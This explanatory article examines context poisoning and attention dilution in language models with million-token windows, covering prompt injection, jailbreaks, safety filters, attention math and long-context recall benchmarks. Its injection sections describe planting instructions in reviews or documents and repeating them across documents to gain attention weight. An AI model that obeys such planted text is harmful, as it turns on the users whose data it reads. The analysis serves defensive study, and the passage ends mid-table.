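# Context poisoning and attention dilution in language models with million-token context windows

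## What is a context window, and how does hostile text get into it?

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Tokens are the units of text the model reads, such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. In 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, or a few pages of prose. By the end of 2026 the leading commercial models accept a million, and some smaller developers advertise four or ten million. A window that large lets a model work on a whole code repository or years of a company's filings at once.

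A million-token context window lets in a lot of text that nobody has checked. Context poisoning happens when false or hostile content in that text steers the model. Attention dilution happens when the model gives less weight to a fixed passage as more text surrounds it. Both bear on whether longer windows make models easier to attack, and they may have opposite effects.

### One stream of text

A common rule of thumb is that a token is three quarters of an English word, but this is now somewhat high for some models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for developers, a million tokens holds about 750,000 words on its older models but only about 555,000 on those since Claude Opus 4.7, which use a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Window sizes in tokens therefore aren't exactly comparable across models, though a difference of a third is small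 when windows have grown by a factor of hundreds.

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines a context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. This covers the user's messages, the model's replies, and the results of any tools the model calls, which are programs such as a web search or a file reader. Each turn stays in the window in full and becomes part of the input for the next one. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools repeatedly to finish a task with little supervision, can fill a large window mostly with material that its user never chose or looked at.

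The system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, comes first. In Anthropic's walk-through of Claude Code, its programming agent, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, and the user never sees it. The next 680 tokens are notes that the model wrote to itself in earlier sessions, and another 280 describe the computer it is running on. All of this is loaded before the user types anything.

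The model receives everything in the context window as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where the system prompt ends and where a document begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model applies the same computation to all of them. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, some Claude models get a short line after each tool call stating how much of the window remains. That line comes from the platform, but it is in the same sequence as any web page the tool has just fetched.

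A database can take commands through one channel and data through another, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives both through the same channel. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over documents. This works much of the time, but it is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails.

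### Injections, jailbreaks and filters

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool output, and the user is usually the victim.

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise forty reviews of a hotel, and one reviewer has added a sentence asking any AI system that reads the page to end its answer with a remark about penguins. If the summary ends with that remark, the injection has worked. The reviewer needed only a place to leave text that a model would later read, not an account with the AI company or access to the user's machine. This injection is harmless, but if the same model can also send email or edit files, a reviewer could ask it to do something harmful.

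A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It overlaps with direct injection but is not the same. If a customer persuades a shop's order-tracking assistant to write a sonnet, that is a direct injection because it overrides the shop's instructions. It is not a jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse sonnets. Getting the same assistant to explain how to make a dangerous chemical would be a jailbreak.

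Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 12 of 100 hotel summaries end with penguins, the rate is 12%. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers test and what they count as success. A crude scoring program that searches for the word "penguins" would count a summary as a successful attack even if it mentions them only to warn the user about an odd request in one of the reviews.

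Besides training the model, developers can add a safety filter, also called a guardrail, which is a separate model or classifier that screens inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* tells developers to plan for classifiers that can decline requests. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities and a restricted release, does not include these classifiers, so a company can release a model with or without the filter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many flagged questions to the newer Fable 5.2 go to a less capable model instead of being declined. In most applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

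A filter can miss unsafe inputs or flag harmless ones. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither measure is much use without the other, since a filter can reach 100% unsafe recall by flagging everything. A filter also has to process an input to judge it, so a very long input is a problem for the filter as well as for the model behind it.

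### Two senses of context poisoning

The phrase "context poisoning" has two meanings. In the hostile one, an attacker plants text in the model's context. Indirect injection is the most familiar method, but the planted text need not contain an instruction. For example, a web page that gives a false phone number for a bank can change a model's answer if the model treats the number as correct.

Accidental context poisoning involves no attacker. For example, a model might misread a figure early in a task and write the wrong value into its reply. Each reply becomes part of the next input, so the model treats the error as fact in later steps. Notes that carry over between sessions, like those in Claude Code, can preserve the error after the conversation ends. Compaction, which shortens an agent's history to fit the window, usually by summarizing it, can also preserve the error, because a summary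 may keep the wrong figure and drop the passage that would have exposed it.

Experiments on injection, refusals and safety filters deal with hostile context poisoning, and from here on "context poisoning" without a qualifier means the hostile kind. Accidental poisoning matters mainly for agents, which may build on their own earlier output for hours. The two kinds need different remedies. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions is unlikely to catch a wrong number that the model itself wrote down.

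### From four thousand tokens to ten million

Alderson recalls in *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a window of 4,096 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted one of the makers of NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, as saying that they had about 1,500 words to work with in the summer of 2022 and up to 1.5 million by November 2024.

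Cost helped limit the size of context windows. In August 2024 the company Magic announced a model with a window of 100 million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large conventional model of the time, would need 638 high-end graphics processors per user just to store its working data for an input that long. Magic designed its own model to avoid this. Windows of a million tokens became the norm among the large developers. When Claude Sonnet 4 reached that size in 2025, Willison described Anthropic as catching up with Google and OpenAI.

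Prices also fell, which makes people more likely to use the full window. In March 2026 Anthropic began charging its standard rate across the full million tokens for two of its models. Willison (2026), in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, found this surprising because Google and OpenAI were then charging extra for prompts above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens respectively.

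Million-token context windows were common by late 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token window for it and for the company's three other current models, including the cheapest. Alibaba released a preview of its flagship Qwen4-Max, with a window of up to a million tokens, on 11 November (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window*, 2026) and made the model generally available on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026).

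Smaller firms have gone further. The start-up Subquadratic announced a four-million-token window on 2 December in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Another start-up, Mirendil (2026), states that its model Fern holds up to ten million tokens, enough for days of an agent's work. The first version, Fern 0.1, was not yet open to the public when the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) covered it on 28 October in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*. Refiant had already launched a suite called Protea with a ten-million-token window in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

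Converting these numbers into pages takes some guesswork. Alderson allows 500 to 1,000 tokens to a page, which makes a million tokens 1,000 to 2,000 pages, or four to five novels. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages or more, which would make a million tokens at least 2,500 pages. Estimates for code also vary. 杨 equates Mirendil's ten million tokens with nearly 500,000 lines, or about 20 tokens a line, while Magic assumed 10. The page counts below span Alderson's range and Anthropic's 500-page figure, and the last column gives the share of a full window that a 60-token instruction takes up.

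| Model | Date | Window in tokens | Rough size | Share of a 60-token instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 4,096 | 4 to 10 pages | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1 million | 1,000 to 2,500 pages | 0.006% |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 1 million | 1,000 to 2,500 pages | 0.006% |
| SubQ Savant | December 2026 | 4 million | 4,000 to 10,000 pages | 0.0015% |
| Fern 0.1 | October 2026 | 10 million | about 500,000 lines of code | 0.0006% |

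These are maximum sizes, and many users stay well below them. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*, that the enterprises his firm has worked with typically stop at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million. Whedon sells longer windows, so he has an interest in calling the existing ones underused, but his figure is still useful. A 60-token instruction makes up between 0.03% and 0.06% of an input that size. The amount of text a model accepts doesn't show how well it uses that text.

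### Sixty tokens in a million

Sixty tokens is two or three sentences. They make up 1.5% of a 4,000-token input, and a person who skims the text has a fair chance of noticing them. In a million-token input they make up 0.006%, a share 250 times smaller.

The same calculation can also help an attacker. An attacker could plant 15,000 tokens in a million-token input and take up only 1.5% of it, though that is more than three times what GPT-3.5 could take in at once. Long attacks that would not have fitted into a 2023 context window can now take up a small part of one.

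Nobody is going to read such an input in full. At 250 words a minute, a brisk pace for an adult, reading a million tokens of English takes 37 to 50 hours. Subquadratic reports that Savant begins its answer to an input of that length after about 10 seconds, and to one of four million tokens after 45 seconds. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. A week of a careful reader's time costs far more, and the user presumably chose the model to avoid the reading. Spot checks would probably miss the planted text too. A reviewer who spends an hour on the input gets through 15,000 words, at best about 2.7% of it, and has roughly that chance of coming across planted sentences that could be anywhere. With agents, there may be no time to check at all, because the input grows while the task is running. Checking the input therefore falls to safety filters and the model itself.

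When a model computes each new token, it divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens before it, so a passage should lose influence as more text is added around it. In a million-token input, 60 hostile tokens make up 0.006% of the text. If Claude Code's system prompt contained a 60-token rule against obeying instructions found in documents, that rule would also make up 0.006%. The whole 4,200-token prompt would make up 0.42%. Going by length alone, the shares of hostile and protective text shrink by the same factor as the input grows, so a longer window should favour neither side.

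The two effects may not cancel. The system prompt is always at the beginning, while an attacker may have some choice of where to put the hostile text and can repeat it across many documents. But an attacker who leaves a sentence on a web page often doesn't know what other text will surround it, or how much. The user's own request usually comes near the end, close to where the model starts writing, which may protect it. Finding out which of these factors matters most requires experiments rather than arithmetic. Most security experiments so far have used inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, so applying their results to a full million-token window is extrapolation.

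## Why does attention thin out as the input grows?

A model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and turns the scores into attention weights. A relevant 60-token instruction can therefore get far more than 0.006% of the attention, which is its share of the tokens in a million-token input. As the input grows, though, the instruction needs a higher score to keep the same weight.

### From scores to weights

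Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which all follow the same procedure but with different learned parameters. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, which encodes what information would be useful at that position; a key, which encodes what information is available there; and a value, which holds the information itself.

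To update the current position, the head compares its query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the list's length. This gives one score $z_j$ per token. The head then raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This rule is the softmax function, and $w_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. The head's output is the average of all the values, weighted by $w_j$.

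Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If we add a fourth token with a score of 1, the weight on the first falls to 0.76, although its score hasn't changed. An exponential is never zero, so every added token, however irrelevant, reduces the weights of the others.

### One relevant token among a million

Suppose an input has $N$ tokens. One of them is relevant, and its score exceeds the scores of the other $N-1$ tokens, which are all equal, by a gap of $\Delta$. The common part of the scores cancels in the fraction, which leaves

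$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N - 1}$$

With a score gap of 10, the relevant token gets about 22,000 times as much attention weight as any one distractor. It therefore outweighs all the distractors combined in an input of 4,000 tokens, but not in an input with a million distractors. To keep the relevant token's weight at one half in an input of $N$ tokens, the gap has to be $\ln(N-1)$.

| Tokens in the input | Weight when the gap is 10 | Gap needed for a weight of one half |
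|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 8.3 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 11.8 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 10 million | 0.002 | 16.1 |

The required gap grows slowly, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. But a trained model's parameters are fixed, and softmax does not widen the gap when the input gets longer.

Real distractors don't all score the same, and Bansal and colleagues prove a bound that counts only those scoring close to the target. If $m$ tokens score within $\Delta$ of the target, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$. A hundred exact ties therefore keep its weight below 1%, whatever else is in the input. So a million tokens of unrelated text may reduce the target's weight less than a few thousand that resemble it, such as similar functions in a code repository.

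Longer passages receive more attention than single tokens because their tokens' weights add up. If each of an instruction's 60 tokens had a pre-softmax score 10 higher than every other token's, together they would receive 57% of the attention in a million-token input. An attacker who repeats an instruction across many documents therefore raises its combined weight.

Within one head, the ratio of the weights on two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, because $N$ cancels out. So adding filler doesn't change the weight on a hostile instruction relative to a rule against it, as long as the scores stay fixed. The scores may change, though, because a token's position can affect its score.

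### What the theorems prove

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal statement of dilution in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, crediting the observation to work from 2020 and 2022. They trained small transformers on a memory task in which each sequence contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit, or read back the last bit written. Transformers trained on 512-symbol sequences made sporadic errors on unusual sequences, such as those in which almost every instruction was "ignore". An older recurrent design, which carries a running memory from token to token, made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

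Liu and colleagues considered dilution as one of several explanations for their models' errors. They proved that if the parameters and internal representations have limited size, every attention score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ for some constant $\sigma$. Setting the gap to $2\sigma$ in the worked formula then gives the largest possible weight, which must fall as the sequence grows. When they trained models to concentrate their attention, errors fell by a factor of ten but didn't disappear, so dilution can't have been the only cause.

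In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) showed that the bound on scores follows from the architecture. A model has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so its scores can't grow without limit. This means that for any threshold above zero, every token's attention weight falls below it once the input is long enough. The researchers also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at that size but approached an even split as they kept doubling the set.

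Whether a million tokens is long enough for the theorem to matter depends on the spread, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. When Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. No token can outscore another by more than the spread, so a head with a spread of 5.8 can give one token at most 8% of its attention at 4,000 tokens. At a million tokens the limit would be 0.03%. But the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, and a head with a spread of 14.8 could still put 72% of its attention on one token in a million. These million-token figures assume that the spread stays the same as at 4,000 tokens. If it does, a few heads could pick out a single token from a very long input, although most are already diffuse in fairly short ones.

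### Attention sinks and position bias

Attention weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant. In trained models, much of the spare attention goes to the first token or first few tokens, called attention sinks, which often carry little meaning. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), sinks form there because every later position can attend to the first tokens. In a 4,096-token transcript of an agent's work, a conventionally fine-tuned model put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. The paper's training method raised this to 41.4%.

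*FocuSFT* uses "attention dilution" for the combined effect of sinks and position bias, but these work differently from the drop in attention weights caused by adding text. A sink that absorbs half of the attention halves every other weight, at any input length, while growing the input from 4,000 tokens to a million can divide a weight by up to 250. Sinks also make it harder to measure attention to a system prompt, which usually sits at the start, because heavy attention on the prompt's first token is little evidence that the model is using the instructions in it.

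Position bias means that a token's location affects how much it influences the model. ALiBi, a method of encoding position, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current position. In a model that uses ALiBi, a system prompt loses weight as the conversation grows, even relative to a hostile document added later. Other models can develop a bias toward the beginning or end of the input during training.

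The way a model encodes position can also cause failures that look like dilution. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models (345 million parameters) on 8,000-token inputs. One used the common rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating queries and keys. It found a single planted item every time at 8,000 tokens but never at 16,000. An otherwise similar model with a modified encoding still found it 99% of the time at 16,000. Both models had the same number of competing tokens at that length, so dilution alone can't explain the first model's failure.

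Measurements of attention sinks stop well short of a million tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report work by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing cut this to 4.8%. That work covered inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

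Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about one million parameters on 96-token sequences and tested them on up to 768 tokens. They found that the attention sink came mainly from the training objective. A model trained to predict every token put 31.6% of its attention on the first token, while the same design trained only to give the final answer put 4.9% there. The two models retrieved planted items about equally well.

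They also conclude that sinks and position bias are separate problems, because the gated model had a smaller sink but seemed to favour recent text more strongly. The evidence for this is weak. When the input was divided into tenths, the gated model's recall rose from about 22% in the first tenth to 50% in the last, but when it was divided into quarters, recall was 36% in both the first and the last. Training one ungated design repeatedly also produced sinks of 9% to 46%, a wider range than the difference between designs.

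Rizwan and colleagues only propose a test for million-token inputs. They plan to measure Kimi K3, a model with public weights and a million-token window, at seven lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. They will consider the attention sink resolved if the first token gets under 5% of the attention at every length, and unresolved if it gets over 20% at any length. The paper reports no results from these runs, so the question in its title is still open.

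### Does accuracy fall with attention?

Bansal and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that could write out its reasoning before answering. They hid one error in a log of bank transactions, added more valid transactions around it, and measured the share of attention on the faulty transaction, averaged over all heads and layers. They then used the input itself to briefly retrain the parameters that produce queries, left the keys and values unchanged, and repeated the test.

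| Input tokens | Attention on the error | Accuracy | Attention after query training | Accuracy after query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.46 | 36% | 0.42 | 28% |
| 2,536 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
| 5,120 | 0.11 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 10% |
| 9,560 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.25 | 8.4% |

A second task, finding a faulty line of code, gave a similar result. As the input grew from 512 to 10,000 tokens, attention on the faulty line fell from 0.64 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 50% to 10%.

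These numbers roughly fit the formula, which implies that the odds $w/(1-w)$ are inversely proportional to input length. The odds fell 20-fold when the bank logs grew 19-fold, and 13-fold when the code inputs grew 20-fold. This is only a rough check, because the formula describes one head and the measurements average over many heads.

The query training is better evidence that dilution causes some of the errors, because it raised attention and accuracy together on long inputs. But dilution doesn't explain all of them, because after the training, accuracy still fell by half between 512 and 2,536 tokens while attention stayed almost the same. A longer log also gives the model more arithmetic to check, and the model can't identify the relevant transaction until it has checked. Some of the lost attention may therefore result from failing at the task.

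Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, used an easier task to separate the two. They kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact's tokens fell in the attention ranking and lost weight, and answers got worse on average in all four models tested. The fall in ranking isn't predicted by the simple formula, in which the relevant token always scores highest. In these models, some of the added text outscored the fact.

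### Length-aware softmax

Since the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that also grows logarithmically. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (2025) multiplies them by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a learnable constant. The term $e^{\Delta}$ in the formula then becomes $N^{s\Delta}$, which outgrows the number of distractors whenever $s\Delta$ exceeds 1. *SharpDraft* (2026) applies a related correction to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

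Hu and colleagues tested a mild version on a model they had trained on 8,000-token inputs. Beyond that length, they multiplied the queries by $1 + 0.1\ln(N/8192)$, without retraining. At 64,000 tokens this raises every score by only about 21%. But in a head with a gap of 10, it multiplies $e^{\Delta}$ by $N/8192$, the same factor by which the input has grown, so the weight stays the same. Heads with smaller gaps get only part of the correction.

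At 64,000 tokens, the effect of the correction depended heavily on the task. It raised accuracy from 1% to 100% at finding a single planted item, and from 0% to 83% at finding one item among several similar ones. On variable tracking, in which the model follows a value through a chain of assignments, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 21%. The same model scored 54% on variable tracking at 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 it scored 17% without the correction and 19% with it. Dilution therefore explains most of the failure at simple lookup, but the failure to follow a chain seems to have some other cause. At 128,000 tokens, the longest input in this test, the corrected model still found single items 98% of the time, but it found items among similar ones only 48% of the time.

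Veličković and colleagues propose a different correction, adaptive temperature, which sharpens attention while the model is running. They also warn against attending only to the top-scoring token. If a head ranks the wrong token first, sharpening makes the error worse. Sharpening multiplies all the scores, which also widens the difference between an injected instruction and a protective rule, so whichever already scored higher gets more attention.

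### Sparse attention, gates and added sinks

Sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace softmax with entmax, which calculates a threshold from the scores and ignores every token below it. A parameter $a$ controls how sparse the attention is. In the example of one relevant token among equal distractors, that token receives all the attention once its score exceeds theirs by at least $1/(a-1)$. At $a = 1.5$, the required gap is 2, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

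Vasylenko and colleagues prove that entmax can keep a token's weight constant as text is added, which softmax cannot do. In practice, this depends on the scores, because tokens that tie with the target still share its weight. A fixed threshold can also discard too much in long inputs, so they add a learned adjustment for length. On an artificial task, a small model with this adjustment, trained on 64-token sequences, recalled associated items with 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens, about a thousand times the training length.

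Other designs select blocks of text and attend only within them. Hu and colleagues compared two such designs, both of which kept attention about equally concentrated as inputs grew. One, Native Sparse Attention, ranked the block with the planted item first in 29% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 10% at 64,000. The other, HiLS, did so in 97% and 98% of cases at the same lengths, and it still found single items 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens. Concentrated attention therefore helps only if the model selects the right text. A block selector may also skip a system prompt unless the designers force it to include one.

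Gates and added sinks do less to reduce dilution. An added sink is a token, or an extra term in the softmax denominator, where a head can put spare attention harmlessly. Xiao and colleagues found earlier that a model reading a continuous stream broke down when the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and keeping four of them fixed this. But an added sink increases the softmax denominator, so it can't raise the weight on a relevant passage. A gate can remove the need for a sink, which frees attention for other tokens, but those tokens still compete with each other.

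Kimi K3 avoids softmax in most of its layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory, and only the other 24 compute attention weights over all the tokens. The dilution described by the formula can occur only in those 24. The 69 layers with fixed-size memory instead have to discard some information as the input grows.

### Can a small weight still have a large influence?

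A low attention weight doesn't prove that a passage has little effect, as Liu and colleagues note about their own theorem. A head's output depends on the values as well as the weights. If the values of irrelevant tokens contribute nothing in the direction that encodes the answer, the relevant token alone determines the output in that direction, even with a weight of 0.02. A later normalisation step, which rescales the output to a standard size, can then restore the signal to full strength.

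The irrelevant values needn't be exactly zero for this to work. Suppose they are random, independent, about as large as the relevant one, and average zero. Their combined noise then shrinks as their number grows, and the signal exceeds it by a factor of about $e^{\Delta}/\sqrt{N}$. With a gap of 10, that factor is about 350 at 4,000 tokens and still 22 at a million, although the weight has fallen to 0.02. Real text fits these assumptions less well, because the values of related passages point in similar directions and an attacker can choose text whose values do too. The model also usually adds a head's output to information from earlier layers before normalising the sum, so a weak signal can still get lost.

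Some evidence supports the objection. Liu and colleagues found models that gave the correct answer while putting more attention on a wrong token than on the right one. When they multiplied each attention weight by the size of the token's value vector, the right token ranked first. Mudarisov and colleagues deleted all but the most heavily weighted tokens from each head's input and measured how many the model needed to keep its performance. The model needed substantially fewer when they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Part of the harm from deleting tokens therefore came from the output shrinking, which a model can correct.

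Averages can also hide specialised heads. An average weight of 0.04 could mean that every head puts 4% of its attention on the target, or that one head in 25 puts all of its attention there and the rest put none. A model of the second kind might still use the target well. The same caution applies to *LongGuard* (2026), which found that average attention on the unsafe passage inside safety filters fell three- to fivefold as inputs grew 128-fold.

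Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured influence more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by identical text and tracking the difference between its internal states. If influence followed an even share of attention, this difference would fall as $1/t$ after $t$ tokens. In trained models it fell more slowly beyond the first layers, roughly as $1/t^{0.55}$ to $1/t^{0.7}$, over at most about 2,000 tokens. If that rate continued, a 250-fold increase in the following text would reduce a prompt's influence by a factor of 21 to 48. No measurement at a million tokens confirms this, and the bound Xiang proves is too loose to be useful even at the lengths tested.

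So the objection seems right about the size of the effect, but the prompt's influence does decline. Dilution contributes to this decline. When Xiang raised the scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution, the decline stopped in models early in training. A similar adjustment made models follow instructions more closely, though they also began to echo the instructions in their answers.

The experiment kept the later text identical, but in ordinary use the model writes some of that text. An injected instruction that changes an early reply can therefore keep influencing later ones even after the model has stopped attending to the instruction, and the experiment did not measure this effect.

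## How well do models use what is in a very long input?

Researchers also test recall directly, because attention weights alone don't show whether a model can use a passage. They put a fact somewhere in a long input, ask a question that depends on it, and score the answer.

Answering questions about a very long input takes at least four abilities. Suppose a user pastes in a thousand pages of a firm's correspondence. The model can find the date of the Harlow invoice by literal matching, because the passage contains the same words as the question. To find out whether any supplier has gone bankrupt, it may need to match by meaning, since the only relevant letter might say that Harlow has called in the administrators. To add up everything Harlow charged in a year, it must combine several passages. To check whether Harlow worked out a discount correctly, it must reason with hundreds of irrelevant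 pages in the input.

Security depends mostly on the harder abilities. Nobody knows an attacker's wording in advance, so a safety filter has to recognise hostile text by its meaning. To obey a rule in its system prompt, a model has to apply it to a document that may share no words with the rule. Errors in finding passages also compound when a model has to combine them. If a model finds each passage 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all ten passages needed to answer a question only about 60% of the time.

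### How a needle test works

In a needle test, researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a long filler text, often essays by the investor Paul Graham, and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. They repeat the test with more filler and with the sentence in different positions, which gives a grid of scores by length and position.

One of the questions in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The answer is in a single sentence of the input, called the needle, which says that the best writing tip the narrator received from a college classmate was to write every week. The question and the needle share most of their important words, and nothing else in the input contains those words together, so a model can find the needle by matching words. A near-perfect score shows that the model can retrieve text from every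 part of its window, which early long-context models couldn't do. It doesn't show that the model would find the same advice if the question were worded differently, or distinguish it from similar advice by someone else.

### Harder tests, 2023 to 2025

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the position of relevant information in the input the main concern. They gave models a question and 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when the document came first or last, so accuracy plotted against position was U-shaped. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse when the answer was in the middle than when it had no documents. These inputs were only a few thousand tokens long.

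In 2025, however, Chroma tested 18 models with the needle at 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. Kelly Hong, who co-wrote Chroma's report, repeated this finding in a talk that *P6* (2025) summarises, and suggested that putting important text at the start or end may not reliably help. But a single needle in unrelated essays is easier to find than one document among 20 similar ones, so position may still matter on harder tasks. Neither attackers nor developers can count on a model missing text in the middle of its input or using text at the beginning.

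RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) extended the needle test to 13 tasks, which *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) sorts into retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregating information from the whole input, and answering questions. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens. Later models did much better, but unevenly. On questions that one document could answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.4% at 4,000 tokens to 88.2% at 128,000. On questions that could need several documents, it fell from 71.2% to 63.2%.

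NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle. To answer which character has been to Helsinki, for example, a model has to find the sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum and know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Chroma points out that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs need such outside knowledge, so NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as matching. But a model that answers correctly on a short input evidently has the knowledge, so the lower scores on longer inputs must have some other cause.

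That weakness remained in October 2026. *UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a NoLiMa accuracy of 1.0% at 128,000 tokens for a model that read the full input. Accuracy rose to 24.83% when a small add-on first selected relevant chunks using the model's own internal representations. The underlying model was unchanged, so some of its failures came from the surrounding text, but it still got about three in four questions wrong. On LV-Eval, another long-context test, the same method added less than five percentage points at 256,000 tokens.

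*Context Rot* varied one thing at a time. Chroma, which ran the study, sells a database for picking out relevant passages, so it stands to benefit if models do badly on long inputs, but the study is carefully designed. The researchers first checked that the filler text did not already answer the question. For each question they wrote eight answers to hide in the filler, called needles, some worded much like the question and some only loosely related to it. They tested every model at eight input lengths, up to the limit of its window. The better models found even the loosely related needles in short inputs, but as the filler grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the close ones.

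Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question, such as advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop in accuracy grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. In context poisoning, a confident wrong answer is the worse failure, because a planted false statement works like a distractor and a model that repeats it confidently gives the user no reason to check.

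Surprisingly, models did slightly better when the sentences in the filler essays were shuffled than when the essays were intact. They also got worse at copying a long list of repeated words, a task that requires no searching. *P6* reports that in a test of conversational memory, all the Claude models did much better with only the relevant parts of a chat history than with a history padded to as much as 120,000 tokens.

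### Failing with the evidence in hand

A model that gives a wrong answer may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two failures in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models can already solve and split each one into evidence and a question. The evidence went at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, counting only exact recitations as correct.

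With 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, as many as without filler. But its accuracy at answering them dropped by 24.2%. Mistral 7B, another open model, also got worse at solving problems it could still recite.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces to make the filler less distracting. Both models still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the models couldn't attend to it.

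| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three numbers | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, school maths | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama, writing code | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, adding three numbers | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, school maths | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Mistral, writing code | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

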